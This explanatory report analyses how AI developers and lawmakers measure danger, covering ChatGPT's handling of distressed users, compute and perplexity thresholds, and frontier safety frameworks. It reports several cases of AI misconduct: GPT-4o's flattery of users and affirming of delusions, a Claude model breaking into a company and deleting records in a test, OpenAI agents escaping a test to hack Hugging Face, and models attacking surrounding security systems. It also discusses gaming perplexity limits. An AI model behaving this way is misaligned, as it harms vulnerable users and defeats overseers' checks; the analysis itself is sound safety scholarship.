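A chatbot can harm someone who is suicidal, delusional or very lonely without writing anything that a filter would block. OpenAI has published detailed scores for how ChatGPT handles conversations with people in these states. It decided to make these conversations a larger part of its safety work after it had to withdraw an update that had done well in its tests.

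### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the new version three days later. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised virtually any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that it fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

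OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

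Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for flattery. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that encouraged vulnerable users. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the good results, despite its testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

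OpenAI said in its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who presses thumbs-up may not yet know whether the advice was good.

The choice probably looks worse in hindsight than it did then, because testers can dislike a model's new tone without having found a danger. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to block a release on its testers' judgement even when the user trial looks good. The second promise is more useful, because a test for flattery won't detect the next problem nobody has thought to measure.

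### How OpenAI defined a good answer

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported on a further update, released on 3 October. The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors wrote ideal answers, rated real ones or advised on the approach.

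OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how the model should behave in each area. For example, it should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming beliefs that have no basis. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that nothing in the sky can do that, suggests ways to calm down and recommends talking to a professional or a friend.

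Most of the published scores come from AI graders, which check the model's answers against OpenAI's policies. Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 answers, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, not with the August version of GPT-5 that it replaced. In the table, a failure is an answer that falls short of the behaviour OpenAI wants.

| Area | AI-graded score, August and October | Fall in failures on that test | Estimated fall in failures in real use | Fall in failures compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
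|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27%, 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The third column can be calculated from the second. For example, failures on the suicide test fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%.

In two of the three areas, the model improved more on the test than in real use. One likely reason is how OpenAI chose the questions. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests were built around cases its existing models handled badly. As with other safety benchmarks, this can exaggerate progress. The August model had scored 80.5% and 87.4% on two older self-harm tests, so its starting score also depends on which questions are asked.

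Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance. If a guide leaves something out, the model won't learn it and the graders won't check for it. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check, and show a smaller improvement in every area. The different comparison model could explain some of that gap, but the clinicians may also have seen faults that the AI graders missed.

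Pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. How much better this is than chance depends on how many answers they approved. If each clinician approved half the answers at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), only slightly less than 71%. In either case, a score of 91% means that the answers met one reasonable standard, and some qualified clinicians would have marked a number of them differently.

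The October update also made the model slightly worse at answering short factual questions, which the distress scores don't cover. On one set of these questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These are small changes on a hard test, but factual accuracy matters for people in distress too, since they may ask about things like the dose of a medicine.

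### From a percentage to people

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on chief executive Sam Altman's statement earlier that month that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. The estimate for possible psychosis or mania was 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, some of whom may be in both groups. These estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

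The true number could be well above or below 1.2 million, because such conversations are so rare that small detection errors can greatly change the estimate. If 1 million of the 800 million users show these signs, a detector that finds 80% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others will flag 800,000 people correctly and about 799,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially.

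The 9% failure rate comes from deliberately difficult conversations, so it can't be multiplied by the 1.2 million to estimate how many suicidal people ChatGPT fails each week. OpenAI's estimate for real use is more relevant, but it gives only a relative change, a 65% reduction in failures. That reduction would leave 42,000 failures a week if ChatGPT used to fail 10% of these people, but only 4,200 if it used to fail 1%. Anyone deciding whether ChatGPT is safe enough for a suicidal relative would need the actual failure rate in real use.

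### Long conversations and what follows them

People in distress may talk to ChatGPT for hours or return night after night, so OpenAI also tested the new model on long conversations. It again chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail, and estimated that the model was more than 95% reliable. This is encouraging because OpenAI considers long conversations particularly difficult.

Even so, a test that grades each conversation separately can miss harm that builds up over several. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI said in its review of the April update that this memory had sometimes made the flattery worse. A user who slowly persuades the model of a delusion may then get bad answers repeatedly, while most other users get none. An average over all conversations would not show that the failures were concentrated on that user.

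The scores also cover only ChatGPT's answers, not what happens to users afterwards. If ChatGPT gives a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, the graders can count a success whether or not the user calls it. Good answers very probably help, and clinicians are well placed to recognise them. But a clinician can't tell from a transcript whether an answer worked, and would have to contact the user to find out.

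### An outside test in the same month

On 14 October 2025, between the update and OpenAI's report on it, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a much less favourable result. CCDH had sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%).

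The gap of 11 answers is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt might narrow this range. There is stronger evidence that both models gave many answers CCDH considered harmful. In an earlier CCDH study, described by Vilcarino (2025), researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and collected 1,200 answers from ChatGPT to 60 prompts, and more than half of the answers were harmful.

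CCDH also found that 99% of GPT-5's answers encouraged the user to continue the conversation, compared with 9% of GPT-4o's (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is less clear that it measures harm. An offer to write more tips for hiding an eating disorder would be dangerous. But OpenAI's example of a good reply to the user frightened by aircraft also ends with a question inviting the user to continue, and few clinicians would want the model to end that conversation abruptly.

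OpenAI objected that CCDH had tested GPT-5 before the October update. It also said that CCDH had used the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, rather than ChatGPT, which had additional protections. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had announced a test of a system that could pass individual messages on sensitive subjects to a model better suited to them (quoted in Willison, 2025).

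Both objections are fair but have limits. The August version had been ChatGPT's default model for about seven weeks before OpenAI replaced it, and people in distress were using it during that time. The point about the API defends ChatGPT well but not the model, since an app made by another company may lack the same protections. CCDH's claim was also broader than its test. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarises it as a finding about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". CCDH was using the result to urge European regulators to intervene, so it had a stake in the outcome, as OpenAI did.

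### How both results can be right

CCDH and OpenAI compared different pairs of models. CCDH compared GPT-4o with the pre-October version of GPT-5. OpenAI's AI graders compared the August and October versions of GPT-5, and its clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o.

Suppose all three models answer the same 100 difficult prompts. GPT-4o fails on 43 and the August GPT-5 on 53, as in CCDH's test, and the October GPT-5 fails on 21. CCDH would be right that the August GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, and OpenAI would be right that its October update cut failures by 60% compared with the August version and by 51% compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI reported nearly the same reductions for suicide and self-harm, 61% and 52%. The match is partly luck, because the prompts and graders were different, but it shows that the two results don't contradict each other. It also suggests that some of OpenAI's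 progress in October may have reversed a decline from the summer.

CCDH and OpenAI also differed on what counts as a bad answer. CCDH's prompts covered eating disorders and drugs, which were not among the three areas in OpenAI's report. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to use "safe completion", giving whatever help its rules allow instead of refusing outright when a request looks suspicious. According to MLex, CCDH thinks this prevents unsafe answers less well than refusal did. A partial answer about drugs could pass under OpenAI's policy and fail under CCDH's, and nobody can say which standard was more sensible without reading the answers.

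### Changes since 2025

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to the standard tests for its later models. But it warned that future scores might not be comparable with that month's 91% because its definitions and tests would change.

In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. For now, this work covers self-harm and harm to others. In internal tests, everyday conversations were about as good with the summaries as without them, and users had no meaningful preference. These results show that the feature doesn't spoil ordinary use. They aren't evidence of safety, because users can like unsafe behaviour, as some did with GPT-4o's flattery.

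The best evidence would come from following users after their conversations. OpenAI already gives new models to a small group before everyone else, so it could ask willing users in both groups how they were several weeks later. Suicide is too rare for a small trial to detect a difference, but OpenAI could ask whether people had slept, seen a friend or contacted a doctor. Withholding a safeguard that probably works raises an ethical objection, but OpenAI could meet much of it by making the comparison during a release that was going to be gradual anyway.

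### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report by the newsletter Platformer, the suits rely mainly on consumer-protection law, as New Mexico's successful case against Meta did. Their outcome may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT.

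Nebraska alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT is a safe tool that "puts safety first" (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026). West Virginia makes a similar claim (Schulz, *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*, 2026). Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by bereaved parents (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Some of the parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and others allege that it told their teenage son a fatal combination of drugs was safe.

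OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

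The average time is reassuring about most teenagers, but not about those in the lawsuits. If 95% of teenage users spent 8 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5% spent 128 minutes, the average would be 14 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night.

OpenAI's published scores could help either the company or the states. OpenAI can cite them as evidence that it looked for failures, reduced them and disclosed the limits of its tests. The October 2025 report is mostly honest about its scope, since its headline figure refers to answers that fall short of OpenAI's desired behaviour and not to harm. The states could reply that few parents read such reports, and that the August model failed 73% of the difficult conversations about psychosis and mania while OpenAI was offering it to the public. That would not prove that OpenAI knew this at the time, because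 the test did not exist when the August model came out and OpenAI ran it on that model only afterwards.

Altman's public remarks can also be read in two ways. Opsahl reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Bird presented this as callous. But a chief executive who openly says that bad things will happen is not promising perfect safety, so the remark may help OpenAI's lawyers more than Iowa's. The company's statements to ordinary customers will matter more than this remark.

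Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, separately from the eight states. It wants a court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC. In November California also sued, alleging deceptive safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)). Because the cases are separate, one court could find a statement about safety misleading while another accepts it.

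The eight states also want changes to ChatGPT. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* cites a Reuters report that they are asking courts to bar OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that such models are "aligned with human values". There is no agreed way to measure such alignment. A judge who granted the request would have to decide what evidence was good enough, and OpenAI would then have a strong reason to produce exactly that evidence.

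## Training compute as a legal measure of dangerous AI

Lawmakers who want to prevent a catastrophe have to decide which AI models need safeguards before anyone uses them, so they can't judge a model by what has already happened to its users, as a court can with a chatbot. Most have based that decision on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for how capable the model will be, and capability is only a rough guide to how much harm the model could do.

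### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate compute before training begins. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers can make this estimate before training, but they can't test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

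A large training run is also hard to hide from an inspector, because it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute used to be a good indicator of a model's ability as well. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no known model had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state laws.

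### The thresholds in force

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares California's and New York's laws with the European Union's AI Act. Its incident-reporting deadlines come from the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 (2025) and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
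|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours |

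In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's threshold is more flexible than California's. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below that figure because of the model's abilities or number of users.

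### How the same ability came to need less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Researchers had measured this years before any of these laws existed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or halved about every 16 months. For more recent models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year.

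At the sixfold rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

| Estimated gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | More than 4 years |
| Threefold a year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 2 years |
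| Sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 15 months |

The true rate is uncertain, and a small developer may learn of the best methods much later than a leading one. But at any of these rates, the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year, even if nobody tries to evade it. The side-impact crash dummy also became outdated as drivers gained weight, though far more slowly.

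Developers have also found ways to improve models without a larger training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that laws on advanced AI were largely written on the assumption that progress would come from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies were already turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while answering a question, and that computation does not count toward the training total.

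### Claude models below 10²⁶

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic has clarified that the totals include the training after pretraining.

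Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the forum post, had made one of these overestimates, guessing that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He now thinks they may have about 450 billion active parameters and have trained on 60 tokens per active parameter, which by the rule of thumb comes to about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. This revision moves his estimate from above California's threshold to below it. Outsiders evidently can't tell which side of the threshold a model is on, though compute may be hard to hide from an inspector in the data centre.

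The EU's law should still cover most of these models because its threshold, 10²⁵, is ten times lower. Anthropic said many of them used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, so some could also fall below the EU's threshold, but the Commission could designate those individually.

California's law has no such fallback. The law very probably covers Anthropic as a company, since its revenue is far above $500 million and Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the duties to publish a report and disclose incidents apply only to individual models above that threshold, and Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. If he is right, Claude Opus 4.7, which broke into a real company and deleted its records during a test, is not a "frontier model" under California law.

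So far this has made little practical difference, because Anthropic publishes long system cards for its main models anyway. The gap would matter more if a company published only what the law required. SB 53 partly provides for this problem by requiring California's technology department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to make any change.

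Other people on the forum worried that a secret project might now need fewer chips than planners assumed when they proposed international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would then have covered Fable 5 when Anthropic trained it, but would only just cover a model that matched it today.

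### A filter that spares small developers

The main defence of a compute threshold is that it was only meant as a first filter. A start-up with ten employees can't afford the safety department of a company like OpenAI, and most small models are harmless. Out of concern for start-ups, California's lawmakers also added a revenue test, which the California Assembly's committee analysis originally put at $100 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned from outside experts, favoured compute over other measures of a model's cost but recommended combining it with further criteria.

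Lawmakers were also open about the filter's limits. SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation. The filter would become a case of proxy substitution if a company advertised its model as safe because its training compute was below 10²⁶ operations, or if a regulator stopped looking at such models for that reason.

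The filter depends on dangerous models being expensive to train, and that is becoming less true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that each year algorithms become six times as efficient and chips deliver 1.3 times as much computation per dollar. At those rates, the ability that a $100 million training run produces would cost $100 million ÷ (6² × 1.3²), or about $1.6 million, two years later, which many start-ups could afford. If algorithms became only three times as efficient each year, it would still cost less than $7 million.

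Critics also argue that deciding which models to cover took effort away from deciding what their developers should have to do. SB 53 sets an exact compute threshold but largely lets each company decide what is safe enough, including where to set its own capability thresholds. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly's analysis attributes this to opposition to the bill, so the compute threshold did not cause it. Still, the exact number may have made the law look more demanding than it was.

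SB 53's first big test supports the critics' concern about the law's duties. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines reportable incidents mainly by death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so the hack was probably excluded because of its severity, not the model's compute, and a better way of choosing models would not have helped. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

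### Proposed replacements

California's government now wants to rely less on thresholds. In November 2026 it recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). It also wants the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Standards for all companies would close the gap below 10²⁶, but they would have to be light enough for a start-up or vary with the risk, and varying them would require a new way to sort companies.

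A law could also look at what a company spends. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced in December, that would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A covered company could not escape the rules by training its next model more efficiently. It would have to limit the share of its compute that goes to advanced AI research, and wait a set period before using a new model to help with that research. The bill would not cover a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

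A law could also set its threshold by a model's measured ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single scale that lets researchers compare models that never took the same tests. A threshold on such a scale would not go out of date as algorithms improved. But a regulator could apply it only after training, and developers would have a reason to make their models score badly to avoid safety duties.

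Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures relate more directly to the danger many researchers now fear most, that AI will improve itself faster than people can check it. But they depend much more on a company's own records than a count of training operations does.

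### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). To measure ability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

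Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity accounts for better pretraining algorithms, because they let a model reach a lower perplexity with the same number of operations.

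But a developer can raise perplexity without making the model much less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler version. Suppose a developer changes the model with a perplexity of 8 so that it gives the correct token a probability of only one in a million on 1% of tokens, and leaves it unchanged on the rest. Its loss rises from 2.08 to 0.99 × 2.08 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 2.20 and its perplexity to 9, so it looks like a weaker model by this measure.

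### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in response, but raised three objections. First, pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of ability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan also compared o3 with GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but scored only 137 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

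Kaplan's second objection is that companies could very easily make their loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues agree that perplexity can be gamed, but think auditors could catch the worst cases by reading the training code and data, and by training a model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

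Pachocki had already conceded part of the first objection. He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea. Larsen and colleagues treat that weakness as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one. They support the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. However, they warn that companies would accumulate unused algorithmic improvements and could advance very quickly once a limit was lifted. The third objection is harder to answer with later additions, because if Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity alone could make models more dangerous in the meantime.

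Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, but they want the limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan recommends tracking this more directly by measuring, alongside loss, a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

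## AI companies' own thresholds for dangerous models

Several AI companies have written their own rules for dangerous models, called frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to what a model can do instead of how much computation went into training it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. A model's abilities are a more direct measure of its danger than its training compute. But the company bound by a threshold also writes it, chooses the tests for it and can change it.

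### How a framework works

Most frameworks have four steps:

1. The company names the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
2. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make such a catastrophe more likely.
3. It chooses tests to show whether a model has crossed a threshold.
4. It promises extra safeguards for any model that has, or promises to stop work until it has them.

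A danger can be left out at any of these steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely, and one is that the risk must be measurable. That version moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings. This is an understandable reason for not setting a threshold, but it concerns the difficulty of testing, not the size of the danger.

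OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its framework. The first version had a threshold for content "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. The revised version tracks only risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument for removing it unconvincing. Anthropic also left persuasion out of its commitments, because it thought the ability was not well enough understood. OpenAI's other rules still prohibit political manipulation, but a model could be very good at manipulating voters and stay below every threshold in both companies' frameworks.

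The two companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. OpenAI has one for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. The same hacking ability could therefore require OpenAI to halt development without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

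At the third step, the tests are proxies too. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the frontier, calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and leaves the threshold scores blank for each company to fill in. OpenAI describes its automated tests in similar terms. It can supplement them with "deep dives", such as assessments by outside experts, and an internal committee then weighs all the evidence. This process makes a single misleading score less dangerous, but it also gives the company more room for judgement.

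### OpenAI's highest cyber threshold

OpenAI's highest risk level is "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company tested GPT-6 Astra against this wording. It first used ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also discovered and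 used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

This evidence is narrower than the threshold. ExploitBench uses known flaws, while the threshold concerns unknown ones, and the experts' examples come from one browser and one operating system, not "many" critical systems. OpenAI still concluded that Astra was Critical. That was the cautious choice, since a company that waited for proof on many systems could act too late. But under the same wording, OpenAI could also have emphasised the word "many" and kept Astra at the lower "High" level. In 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*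 had said that the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high. OpenAI had a model above it less than 17 months after publishing that version of the framework.

Once a model is Critical, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests with jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the security systems around a very hard task instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests. Astra never did, though it may have recognised the traps. These are large improvements, and OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the refusals. But OpenAI decides case by case how effective each safeguard has to be, so an outsider can't tell whether it chose the required refusal rate before seeing the 91.5%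 result or based it partly on that result.

### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Eight days earlier, it had changed a footnote in the standard.

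The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people inside the company working for a foreign government. The footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, so a reader who skipped the footnote would not learn that the standard excludes the insiders best placed to steal a model.

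Anthropic (2026) calls the revision "minor" on its policy page, and it gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The weapons threshold behind ASL-3 concerns large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights. For the threshold on AI research, it saw the main danger as an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which would not require theft.

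Critics replied that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it was minor without knowing how many employees could request access. If 300 of 1,000 employees could, for example, the standard would cover only the 700 with the least opportunity to steal. They also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. The standard still covers organised criminals, but a company that can't stop a dishonest engineer may not be able to stop a criminal who has that engineer's password.

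The timing made critics suspect that Anthropic's security met the new wording but not the old. *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the decision as a precaution, which Anthropic's policy allowed before the company was sure that a model needed the higher standard. This only partly answers the critics, because the policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is reasonable when applied to amateur weapon-makers. Even so, the most natural explanation for changing the wording that week is that the old version was harder to meet than Anthropic had expected. Public evidence doesn't show whether the company ever broke its own rule.

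A second complaint concerned ASL-4, the next level up. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. This is correct, but "quietly" is a little unfair. In March 2025 Anthropic had written in its change log that it would no longer promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below, because it thought this would add unnecessary complexity. Someone who remembered the promise but hadn't read the log would not have known about the change.

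### The rewrite of February 2026

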